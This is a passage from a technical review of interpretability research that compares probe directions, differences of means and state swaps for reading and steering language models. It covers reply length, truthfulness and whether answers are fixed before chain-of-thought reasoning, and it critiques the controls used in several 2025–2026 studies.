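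The ranking is reversed for reading. The probe direction classifies almost every state correctly because it relies on the copy that the model doesn't use. The difference of means classifies about 98% of states correctly, and c alone 84%.

Taking a larger step along the probe direction is a poor remedy. Moving c by 1 would take a step of 100, which would also move d from −1 to 99. Normally, d stays within a few tenths of −1 or 1. In a real network, later layers would receive activations unlike any that occurred in training.

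As Sadeghi and Becker explain, multiplying the discriminant's weights by the covariance of all the states, with both classes pooled, recovers the difference of means. If long and short replies are equally common in the example, c has a pooled variance of 2, d has 1.01, and their covariance is 1. The product is

(2·2 + 1·200, 1·2 + 1.01·200) = (204, 204)

This points in the same direction as (2, 2).

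Steering along the difference of means can fail too. If there were 99 unused copies of c instead of one, all with the same difference in means, the direction would weight all 100 numbers equally. A step of length 4 would then move c by only 0.4, and the reply would stay short.

### Comparing the two directions in real models

To find out where between the two directions steering works best, Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions that runs from one to the other:

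w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The term λI adds λ to every variance, which reduces the extra weight the direction gives to numbers with little noise. In the two-number example, λ = 1 gives a direction proportional to (1, 1.98), and a step of 4 along it moves c by 1.80, enough to change the reply. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means.

They tested 14 such directions in chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The two attributes were whether an answer to a question was true and whether a review was positive. For truth, they measured steering by comparing the log-likelihood of the true answer with that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive versus negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

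The best directions for reading had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The best directions for steering lay closer to the difference of means in all six combinations of model and attribute, and in 59 of 60 combinations when the comparison was repeated at ten layers.

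The probe and the steering test used somewhat different texts in the main experiment and more closely matched texts in a second experiment. The table shows the effect of steering along the probe direction when λ equals the average variance within a class, as a percentage of the effect of steering along the difference of means. In the main experiment, the probe direction at this λ was the best reading direction or close to it.

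| Attribute | Model | Main experiment (%) | Matched texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21 | 29 |
| | Qwen | 25 | 19 |
| | Gemma | 64 | 130 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76 | 22 |
| | Qwen | 79 | 34 |
| | Gemma | 100 | 54 |

In most cases the reading direction steers much less well than the difference of means, but the gap depends heavily on the set-up. Gemma's 130% arose mainly because the difference of means lost two-thirds of its effect when the texts changed. Llama's 22% overstates the problem, because with matched texts the best reading direction for sentiment was much closer to the difference of means. A direction between the two sometimes steered better than either. For sentiment in the main experiment, it steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means, but with matched texts this advantage persisted only in Qwen.

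These tests scored fixed answers and single next words, so they can help an experimenter choose a direction but do not show whether a model plans its reply.

### Used and unused parts of one direction

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines a single probe direction that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual statements wrongly and used a sparse autoencoder to split its state at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a tiny change in each would affect the choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

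Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it for 27%. Ablating equally many features that only the probe weighted highly flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. All outputs were still valid answers. The probe's reading, however, shifted by 24% without the probe-only features, compared with 5% without the shared ones.

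The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The model therefore uses the probe-only features to some extent, and the original difference may be partly due to ranking and testing on the same statements.

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model depends on some of what lies along it. A steering vector with the probe's weights would change both the parts the model uses and the parts it doesn't, and much of the vector's length could lie along the unused parts. An intervention can also flip answers without making the model more truthful. In a test with 16 shared features, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

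### Attempts to steer correctness

A better choice of direction doesn't always help. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on puzzles that require combining six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out every calculation and can return to an earlier step if it gets stuck. It solved 71% of the puzzles. Probes on its hidden states could predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution.

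Because the model was small, they could test probe directions, differences of means and directly optimised vectors at many layers, positions and strengths. They compared each steered run with an unsteered run on the same problem. In their main tests on attention heads, with 256 problems each, steering along the difference of means corrected at most 5 answers and made 4 correct answers wrong. An optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering all 22 heads along their probe directions corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Neither reversing the sign of the difference of means nor steering randomly chosen heads gave a consistent gain. Steering at more steps mainly spoiled more answers.

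Because so few answers changed, these tests could have missed an improvement of one or two percentage points, but they rule out a large one for the settings tried. The pushes did affect the output, changing the length of the solutions and how often the model went back a step.

Correctness may be unusually hard to steer. To make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the model can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75, but adding the same vector on every puzzle cannot supply that calculation. The model might use an estimate of its progress to decide when to backtrack, but raising that estimate would not provide the right move. Reply length doesn't have this problem, because a model can write a long or short reply to almost any prompt. Failure to steer correctness is therefore weak evidence about attributes like length.

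Kirin also failed to steer correctness in a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. On logic questions, a probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the text stated an answer, and predicted whether the answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.758. Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction. Three used adapters, which are small trained networks that produce the push.

| Way of choosing the direction | Size of test | Result |
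|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 6 tasks per setting | Outputs changed, but success did not improve |
| Difference of means | 6 tasks per setting | Same |
| Probe weights with a calibrated step size | 6 tasks | Same |
| Gradient of a probe's score | 18 scored cases | No better than a random direction |
| Adapter derived from a classifier | 42 scored cases | No reliable effect |
| Adapter trained to favour the correct answer on fixed text | 8 tasks | Worked on fixed text, but not in free generation |
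| Adapter trained by reinforcement learning | 12 tasks | 47.9% success, against 45.8% for a random direction and 43.8% without steering |

These tests are too small to rule out a useful effect, and many of the pushes were very weak. At the highest strength used, a vector of length 1 typically changed each number in the state by 0.0003, compared with up to 0.016 for the calibrated version. The directions also came from older probes, not the one that predicted correctness early in the reasoning. The probe's weights and the difference of means had a cosine of only 0.10, so a failure with one is little evidence about whether the other would work.

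### Other reasons for a failed push

A model may use an attribute even if steering along several reasonable directions fails. One possible reason is that the experimenter steered at the wrong layer. In the Llama model that Sadeghi and Becker tested, probes read truthfulness almost equally well at layers 10 and 28 (AUROC 0.946 and 0.937). But pushing activations along the difference of means raised the true answer's advantage by 0.455 at layer 10 and by only 0.011 at layer 28. An experimenter who tried only layer 28 might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

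Sentiment showed the opposite pattern, with an effect of 0.300 at layer 10 and 1.135 at layer 28. That test measures only the next word, so steering at a late layer can succeed without affecting any plan for later text. Nwadike and colleagues had to leave out the last layer of their four-layer model when optimising vectors for the final answer, because the training signal from later tokens could not reach that layer.

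Steering may also fail because the information is spread over several positions or directions. As with patching, copies at earlier prompt tokens can outweigh a change at the last token.

Steering can also fail when the model encodes a plan nonlinearly. In the earlier example, a number is 0 before short replies and either 3 or −3 before long ones. Adding 3 turns 0 into 3, which lengthens a short reply, but it also turns −3 into 0, which shortens a long one. The same vector has opposite effects on different replies, even though the model uses the number every time. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that the model may encode correctness nonlinearly too. Their steering corrected some answers and spoiled others, which fits that idea but could also happen if steering generally disrupted the model's processing.

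A push that is too small may not cross the threshold at which the output changes. The natural comparison for its size is the gap between the two classes' average states along u. In the two-number example, that gap is 2.83 along the difference of means, and a step of 1 would move c only from −1 to −0.29. The reply would stay short even though the direction is good. If steering still fails across a range of strengths up to at least that gap, this explanation is less likely.

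Later computation can also undo a push, for instance if the model attends again to an instruction in the prompt. Bhardwaj and colleagues report a push that seemed to disappear within the network. In a model that controls a robot arm, a probe at the first layer explained 95% of the variance in how much of a task remained. When they pushed the state along that probe's direction to make the task look 20% further along, separate probes at the 17 later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task.

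Later layers may have cancelled the push or left it unused. The added vector stays in the state unless a layer subtracts it, but a later probe can fail to detect it because that probe reads another direction. Measuring the later states along the original vector, with and without the push, would distinguish the two explanations. The first-layer probe's readings barely changed when the instruction named a different object, so the probe probably relied on the camera images alone. The steering test covered only five demonstrations, with five pushes each.

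### What a successful push shows

Successful steering shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the undisturbed model uses it to produce that output. A large push can activate one of the dormant pathways described in the previous section, or make certain words more likely in a way that ordinary prompts never do.

Sadeghi and Becker used ordinary text to fit a linear map from Qwen's hidden states to Gemma's. They then used the map to transfer Qwen's average difference in hidden states between questions with and without a correct answer. The transferred direction pointed partly away from Gemma's own difference of means (cosine −0.36). But steering along it still raised Gemma's abstention rate on its uncertain errors by 7 percentage points, compared with 18 points for Gemma's own direction and 1 for a random one.

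The carried direction may contain something Gemma uses, since it had a slightly positive cosine (about 0.11) with Gemma's probe. Reversing the carried direction might also have increased abstention, but nobody tested this. Still, the carried direction's success in increasing abstention cannot mean that Gemma normally represents these questions along Qwen's direction.

An experimenter can check how far the steered states lie from ordinary ones. If the states before long and short replies differ by 3 along u, but steering changes the length only with a step of 30, the result is weak evidence about how the model normally sets length. A step within the ordinary range gives better evidence, though it can still create an unusual combination of activation values. Mean ablation along u can also test whether the model relies on that direction for ordinary prompts.

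## The tests applied to response length

Response length is a useful test case because every reply has a length that is easy to count. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) compared length probes with several baselines and then steered along a probe's direction, but they did not try removal or swapping.

### What the length probes found

The tests used three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama, Olmo and Mistral) and seven datasets. In two of the datasets, the prompt asks the model to count up or down to a number, which fixes the reply's length. The other five contain ordinary questions, and one of these is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The researchers sampled replies from the models and kept only those that ended within 1,024 tokens.

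One linear probe predicted the total length of the response from the activations at the last prompt token. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, its average error was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median and 50.5 for a text-only predictor that used the prompt's length and word counts. Surface features of the prompt can account for half of the probe's advantage over the median. The other half could come from other properties of the problem that word counts miss, such as how many calculations it needs.

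The probe's error came fairly close to the limit set by random sampling. When the researchers drew ten new replies to each prompt, a reply's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The probe closed 69% of the gap between the error from guessing the median length and this 34.8-token limit, and the surface features closed 34%.

A second probe used the states at each token of the reply to predict how many tokens remained. The natural baseline is a countdown that starts from the first probe's prediction and subtracts one for each token written. On GSM8K with Llama, the second probe's average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for the countdown and 70.2 for predicting the median. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the second probe's error was lower than the countdown's by more than one token in 13 combinations and higher by more than one token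 in 5.

Beating the countdown shows that the states gain information about length as the reply develops, but the text gains this information too. Once a model has written the last calculation in a maths problem, a reader can tell that the reply will end soon. The study's text-only predictor is given only the prompt, so it can't show how much information the later states add beyond the text written so far.

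Transfer to other datasets was uneven. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat a guess of the new dataset's median length in 29 of 44 tests, while those trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28. The Llama probe trained on GSM8K, which later supplied the steering direction, succeeded on only one of four other datasets. Its direction still may not be specific to maths problems, because a probe can rank replies correctly and have a large error when typical lengths differ between datasets. Rank correlations, which Dong and colleagues used for their transfer test, would help distinguish a failure to rank replies from a difference in typical length.

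### The jump at "Wait"

The second probe's prediction can rise during a reply, unlike a countdown. Merzouk and colleagues measured how it changes when a model writes "Wait", which often means that the model is about to correct itself. Across the 55 occurrences of the word in Qwen3-4B's replies to GSM8K, the predicted remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average. It fell by 0.7 at comparison tokens, which came from similar positions in replies where the probe had been about equally accurate.

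The model may be revising an estimate of how much work remains. Alternatively, the probe could have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever the states encode "Wait", because that word tends to come long before the end of a response in the probe's training data. The comparison tokens were other words, so the comparison doesn't rule this out, as the researchers acknowledge.

One way to address it is to compare instances of "Wait" with each other. If the states encode the work to come, the jump should be larger before long corrections than before short ones. The existing data could give only a rough answer, because there are only 55 instances and 53 of them are in the quarter of replies where the probe did worst.

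### Steering along one slice of a probe

The probe's input is the states of all layers joined into one vector, so its weights divide into one slice per layer. Merzouk and colleagues tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,319 GSM8K problems. They took one layer's slice, scaled it to norm 1, multiplied it by α and added it to that layer's state at every position during generation. The table gives the mean reply length in tokens, with the share of replies that hit the 1,024-token limit in parentheses.

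| α | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 44 (0%) | 318 (25%) | 111 (0%) |
| −8 | 22 (0%) | 58 (0.2%) | 155 (0%) |
| −4 | 145 (0.6%) | 166 (0%) | 213 (0.2%) |
| 0 | 232 (0.5%) | 230 (0.5%) | 227 (0.5%) |
| 4 | 202 (0.8%) | 798 (67%) | 240 (0.7%) |
| 8 | 862 (83%) | 1,023 (99.9%) | 283 (2.1%) |
| 12 | 1,024 (100%) | 1,024 (100%) | 741 (58%) |

At layer 24, reply length rises steadily from 155 to 283 tokens as the steering strength α goes from −8 to 8, and the text remains fairly probable under the unsteered model. The researchers chose this layer and range after seeing the results. At layer 8, setting α to 4 shortens replies when it should lengthen them. At layer 16, the same setting makes two-thirds of replies reach the length limit, and replies are longer at α = −12 than at α = −8.

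The probe's design may explain some of this. Training fitted the slices to work together, and nobody checked whether a single slice predicts length. Suppose a number in layer 8 equals L + 2N and a number in layer 24 equals L + N, where L is the length signal and N is unrelated. A probe can recover the length by doubling the second number and subtracting the first:

2(L + N) − (L + 2N) = L

The slice for layer 8 then has a negative weight, although the number it multiplies rises with length. A positive push along that slice would lower the number when it should raise it. The team trained separate probes for each layer on Qwen3-4B, but not on the model they steered.

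The researchers acknowledge that they ran no random-direction control, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction. They note that at layer 24 negative pushes shorten replies and positive ones lengthen them, which fits a specific effect. But a random vector that slightly raises the score of the end-of-reply token would usually lower it when reversed, so it could produce the same pattern. They also acknowledge that they didn't ablate or patch the natural activity along the direction, or measure whether the steered answers were correct. For these reasons they avoid the word "plan" and leave open whether the model uses the estimate.

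### Hard questions, late positions and elapsed tokens

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before the answer. A linear probe at the token that opens the reasoning predicted the number of reasoning tokens with a correlation above 0.8. To change the length, they steered with the average difference in hidden states between harder and easier maths questions, rather than the probe's direction.

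They added small multiples of this vector, from −0.2 to 0.2, at every layer and position. Negative multiples shortened the reasoning and positive ones lengthened it, while the length of the final answer hardly changed. They conclude that the models "pre-plan" how much to reason. Their evidence does not establish this, because they report no tests that steer with random directions or remove the vector. The vector also separates hard questions from easy ones, so it may represent difficulty rather than planned length.

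Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, compared positions within the same piece of reasoning, which holds the problem and its difficulty constant. They located the point where the model's probability for the first token of the correct answer settled at 0.9 or above, then subtracted the average state before that point from the average state after it. When they pushed the state at layer 18 of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model along this difference, the strength of the push had a correlation of −0.82 with reasoning length. A push of 10% of the typical state's magnitude cut the median reasoning length from 4,746 tokens to 3,256, but accuracy also fell from 72% to about 56%.

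This study has better controls. One was a "value axis", a direction from a guessing game that other researchers had linked to confidence. In a steering test at layer 6, its correlation with length was 0.09, compared with −0.60 for the halt vector. The study also trained the model to produce the steered layer-18 states on its own once it had reasoned far enough to give the right answer. On a set of competition problems, this training shortened the reasoning by 24%. The same training shortened it by 2% with the value axis and lengthened it by 3% with a random direction.

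The halt vector is therefore specific, but the paper calls it a stopping knob and does not claim that it represents a planned length. The paper explains that the vector separates late positions from early ones, so it pushes the model towards what it does at the end of its reasoning. The steering direction in *How Much is Left?* may work the same way. It comes from the probe for remaining tokens, whose number is high at the start of every reply and low at the end, so the direction must also partly separate early positions from late ones.

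Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict how many tokens a model had already written. In sentence summaries, small neural networks predicted this almost perfectly from the attention output of the second layer (R² up to 0.99). For Llama-2-13B, the researchers then measured how well each of the 5,120 numbers in that output predicted the count on its own, and multiplied the best predictors by factors from −10 to 10 during generation.

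When the prompt specified the summary's length, positive factors made summaries shorter and negative ones made them longer. In one example, a seven-word summary shrank to six words with a factor of 10 and grew to nineteen with −10. Multiplying the worst predictors changed little, but this control doesn't match the size of the change, because the same factor alters a large number more than a small one. The method also failed in newer models that share keys and values between attention heads, unless the researchers fine-tuned those models first.

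Moon and colleagues conclude that these units help control output length. The units may do this by counting the words written so far, in which case multiplying the count by 10 could make the model stop as if it had written more. A model can use such a count without having chosen a length in advance, for example by becoming more likely to stop as the count rises.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, probed for both kinds of information in Qwen2.5-7B. Probes could read a reply's length by layer 2 at its last token, when the length is the amount already written, but only from around layer 10 at its first token. The researchers also trained models to count the words in their own replies. This alone barely changed how well the models followed length instructions (on one benchmark, the score rose from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and fell from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B).

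### Four explanations for a change in length

Steering may change the length of a reply because the model uses an estimate of how long the reply should be. It may also change length by directly changing the probability of the token that ends the reply, by changing the model's estimate of the question's difficulty, or by making the writing more verbose.

Measuring the end token's score is not enough to separate the first two. Any steering that lengthens a reply must make ending less likely at some point where the model would otherwise have stopped. Sheng and colleagues found that their vector changed the score of the end-of-reasoning marker more than the scores of other tokens, but the vector could also have this effect by changing an estimate that the model consults.

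The more informative measurement is where in the reply the change occurs. An experimenter can run the model over the same finished reply with and without the intervention, and compare the log-odds of ending at each token t:

Δ(t) = log-odds of ending at t with the intervention − log-odds without it

If the intervention directly suppresses stopping, it should lower the log-odds of ending the response by roughly the same amount at every token. If the model instead compares an estimated length with its current position, raising that estimate from 200 tokens to 300 should lower the log-odds sharply around token 200 but change them little at token 10, which is far from the end under either estimate.

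Sheng and colleagues found a change in the score at the start of the reasoning, which looks more like a direct effect of steering on the output. They also steered at every layer, including the last, where the added vector directly changes the token scores. An experimenter can avoid this direct effect by intervening only at the last prompt token and fixing the reply's first token.

If a steering vector changes response length by changing perceived difficulty, removing the part of the vector that represents difficulty should remove that effect. As with the length eraser described earlier, fitting that part requires prompts where difficulty and length are unrelated. It also requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on length. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, built one from how often 32 models solved each problem.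 The experimenter can also test the vector on tasks such as story writing, where perceived difficulty should affect length less than it does in maths.

A model may write a longer response by using more words for the same reasoning. To detect this, an experimenter can count the steps in a solution and the tokens in each step. The experimenter can also split the reasoning at the first candidate answer, as *Reasoning Shift* (2026) does. In its long-input condition, models shortened the part before that answer by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%, so they mostly cut back on checking.

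Extra length can also come from repetition. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steers towards or away from states associated with the end of reasoning. At strengths up to 0.5, fewer than 1% of outputs fell into loops, but above about 0.8 the models repeated steps without making progress. Average length doesn't show whether the 56 extra tokens that Llama wrote at the highest strength in the chosen range were further calculations, fuller sentences or repetition.

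### Swapping a length that the prompt supplies

The best evidence that a model uses a stored length comes from tasks where the prompt specifies the length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen asked Llama-3.1-70B for sentences with a given word count and final word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope".

One test used pairs of prompts that asked for different lengths but the same final word, limited to pairs whose replies began with the same words. The longer reply was cut off just before the point where the shorter one would end. Then the state at "-word", the token after the number in the prompt, was replaced with the state from the prompt for the shorter sentence. The score of "telescope", the requested final word, rose sharply for swaps between about layers 4 and 18, so the change moved the model toward ending the sentence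 at the shorter length.

Three attention heads in layer 18 read the length from that token. Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches the target length and peaks just before it, as it should if the model uses the target while writing.

Swapping states right after the number is close to editing the instruction. A second experiment avoids this problem by using prompts that don't state the length. Each prompt contained two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third, so the model had to work out the length itself. The researchers replaced the states at the marks that end the first two strings with states from a donor prompt, whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at close to the length of the donor prompt's strings.

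These results show that a model can store a length and use it to determine when to stop, but not that it does so when answering a maths question, where the prompt gives no length to follow or copy.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a test that swaps or flattens the natural variation along a length direction in replies whose length the model chooses itself. For Llama-3.1-8B and GSM8K, the test could go as follows:

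1. On half of the prompts, sample ten replies each and train a separate probe at every layer to predict their average length from the state at the last prompt token.
2. On the other half, pair each prompt with one that is about equally difficult but usually gets longer replies. Swap the whole state at the last prompt token at every layer, and make the model begin with the recipient's usual first token.
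3. If the replies get longer, repeat the swap with only the component along each layer's probe direction. Do the same with a difference-of-means direction, in case the probe relies on an unused copy.
4. Flatten the variation by setting that component to its average over all prompts.
5. Make changes of the same size along a direction for an unrelated attribute.

Suppose the recipient's replies average 150 tokens and the donor's average 250. If the model uses the component to set the length, the partial swap should move the average towards 250, and the mediated share measures how far. Flattening, like any mean ablation, should bring all replies closer to the average length. If the component is an unused correlate, these interventions will change the probe's reading but not the lengths.

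If the whole-state swap in step 2 has no effect, the next step would be to swap more positions, as in the animal test.

The experimenter should also check a null result from flattening by retraining the probe on the flattened states, as in amnesic probing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test necessity.

The experiment is large enough that an average change of three tokens should be detectable. Replies to the same prompt have a spread of 34.8 tokens, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 45. With ten replies per condition on about 660 prompts, random sampling would give the average change a standard error of about 0.8 tokens.

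The experimenter should also run the same procedure on prompts that ask for a set number of words. Swaps are known to work on such prompts in a larger Llama model. If the procedure fails on these prompts as well as on GSM8K, the GSM8K failure would be weak evidence that the model ignores its length estimate.

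## The tests applied to the final answer

Many models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Even when a probe can read the answer before the reasoning starts, the model may reach its conclusion in any of several ways. It may carry its early answer forward and state it at the end, whatever it writes in between. The early answer may instead shape the reasoning, which then leads to the conclusion. Or the model may work out its conclusion from the question and the reasoning without using the early answer.

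### Answers readable before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for early answers in five chat models, Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). The tasks were to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

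Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the model's state at that colon. The researchers computed the probe's direction from 500 training questions by subtracting the average state before "no" answers from the average state before "yes" answers. They then scored 500 new questions by the cosine between each question's state and this direction. The models answered with a letter, but the letter that meant "yes" varied at random, so predicting the letter alone would not have revealed whether the answer was "yes" or "no".

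The table shows the range across the five models, using the best layer for each model and task. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced the reasoning in 50 correct replies per model and task with either three dots or a version edited to imply the opposite answer.

| Task | Probe AUROC | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed by dots (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
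|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10 to 12 | 2 to 14 | 52 to 78 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to 24 | 0 to 20 | 18 to 40 |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 10 to 38 |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 7 to 11 | 10 to 52 | 16 to 54 |

The probes could predict the model's answer from its state even when that answer was wrong. The larger Gemma model got 88% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUROC of about 0.88. The actual AUROC was 0.999.

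Probes did worst on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues infer that models work out those answers while they reason. But for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, replacing the reasoning with dots changed none of the 50 answers on this task, even though the probe's AUROC was only 0.69. Unless the probe missed a stored answer, the model must have used the question to work out its answers after the dots. So an answer that stays the same without the reasoning is poor evidence that the model had stored it beforehand.

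Misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers on anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect. Even if these models use an early answer, the text they have written can override it.

### Steering towards the opposite answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of that direction to the hidden states while the model wrote its reply. They used yes/no questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed each answer towards its opposite. The multiple α ran from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's direction.

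These pushes are large. In their formula, α = 1 moves a state by the full gap between the average "yes" and "no" states, so the smallest push they tried was twice that gap.

On a yes/no task, general damage to the model can look like successful steering. If a push disrupts the model's reasoning so much that its answers become random, half of them will differ from the originals. The random vectors had this effect, with flip rates that generally levelled off at around 50%. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the random vectors did in every combination of model and task. This advantage was clearest in the largest Gemma and Qwen models, mainly because random pushes affected those models less.

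Damage does not always split a model's answers evenly between the two options. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), the researchers steered Qwen3-8B's answers about whether certain files were locked, and large pushes moved the answers towards "unlocked" regardless of direction. If damage makes a model always say "yes", only the "no" answers flip, so the flip rate from "no" to "yes" can reach 100% without any targeted effect.

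Averaging over the two kinds of question helps. Suppose the damaged model ignores the question. It says "yes" with probability q₊ after a push towards "yes", and with probability q₋ after a push towards "no". With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average flip rate is

½[q₊ + (1 − q₋)]

If reversing the vector makes no difference, q₊ equals q₋ and the average is exactly 50%. A higher average shows that the sign of the vector affects the answer.

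The flips have a more basic problem as evidence of an early decision. The push began at the first token after the prompt and continued through every generated token, so it never changed the state at the colon, from which the probe had read the answer. The experiment therefore tests the direction, not the state stored before the reasoning. If anything, a flip shows that the stored state did not fix the answer in that run, because the answer changed even though later tokens could still attend to that state.

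Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from steering at the tokens where the model states its answer. They leave for future work a test that stops steering before those tokens. They argue that this ambiguity concerns where steering acts, not what the direction represents, because they computed the direction only from activations before the reasoning. They take no position on whether steering changes an early commitment, although their abstract makes the stronger claim that models "often determine their answer before generating" the reasoning.

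Randomly assigning the letters rules out the simplest kind of direct bias, because raising the score of "A" would favour "yes" only half the time. But adding the vector could still favour particular words in the reasoning. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the probe directions, they found words such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. They take this as a sign that the direction represents a general concept that determines the answer in context. It also suggests that adding the vector makes such words more likely at every step, in which case the model may simply be basing its answer on the reasoning that the vector led it to write.

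The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly more answers than the random baseline. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models depend more on what they write, but Cox and colleagues did not first show that their method could steer anything else in this model. Another team, whose work on tool calls is discussed below, left GPT-OSS 20B out of its steering tests because the model's architecture requires a different technique.

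### False premises and non sequiturs

Steered models often wrote reasoning that supported the wrong answer. In one example, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him shooting a free throw sound plausible. In another, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall but still concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

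Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when a reply supports the wrong answer with a false premise, non-entailment when it draws a wrong conclusion from true premises, and hallucination when it has both faults. Another language model sorted the steered replies into these groups. It judged a random sample of 200 replies twice. In the first pass, it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as hallucination and 5 as sound. The two passes agreed on 81.5% of the labels.

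The researchers argue from these patterns that steering does not merely damage the model, because the confabulations are coherent and carefully built to support the wrong conclusion. They also argue that steering does not change the answer only by changing the reasoning, because in cases of non-entailment the answer flips although the reasoning does not support it.

I find these replies only partly convincing. Any argument for a wrong answer must contain a false premise or an invalid step, so we should expect these faults in the steered replies. Only their proportions could be informative, and judging those would require a comparison with the unsteered model's wrong answers. More than half of the sample had both faults, and the share of such replies generally grew with the strength of the push, which is what damage would produce. Coherent confabulation is good evidence against damage in the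 replies where it occurs, but the steering has also changed the reasoning in those replies, and the new reasoning may have changed the answer. Non-entailment is evidence against that explanation, but the researchers note that it could also occur if steering biases the answer directly.

### Separating the stored answer from the written reasoning

A state swap at the colon would be a more direct test. The donor would be another question of the same kind to which the model gives the opposite answer, and the experimenter would swap the state at every layer. Two measurements could then separate the possible routes:

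1. **Direct effect:** make the swap, but force the model to follow its original reasoning word for word. If the answer still changes, the stored state affects it without going through the text.
2. **Effect through the text:** make the swap and let the model write new reasoning. Then give that reasoning to an unmodified run on the original question. If the answer changes, the text is enough to carry the effect.

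As in the animal test, the model should start its response with its usual first token, and copies of the answer at other prompt tokens could hide an effect.

Steering a model at only the first generation step can change its whole reply. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by steering along a feature linked to reasoning. With prompts that asked for a direct answer, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one benchmark from 24.5% to 73.3% and lengthened its average reply from 17 tokens to 83. The steering may have worked by changing the first word, but it did not act directly on the final answer, whereas steering at every token can.

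Swaps can also go in the other direction, from written reasoning into a run without any. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes the state at one token of a written solution to a maths problem, pastes it into the last prompt token of a run that has to answer immediately, and checks whether the model now gives the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses the same method and includes solutions that end in a wrong answer, because states from these can still produce the right one.

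The state contains enough information to produce the correct answer when swapped into another run, but the run it came from ended in a different answer, so the information did not determine the conclusion there. Some of the successes may also be trivial. The later paper patches only late layers, where a state taken just before the solution mentions the right number may just make the model write that number.

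### Decisions to call a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model decides to call a tool, such as a weather service, before it starts to reason. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, linear probes predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the other. The scores dropped early in the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end.

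The prompt may explain part of this early success. Some prompts offered no tools, and others offered only tools that did not fit the request. The main results don't include a text-only baseline to measure how much these clues reveal.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models using the average difference between states before tool calls and states before other replies. The table shows how many of 100 test examples per direction changed at the highest steering strength. Qwen could also run without reasoning.

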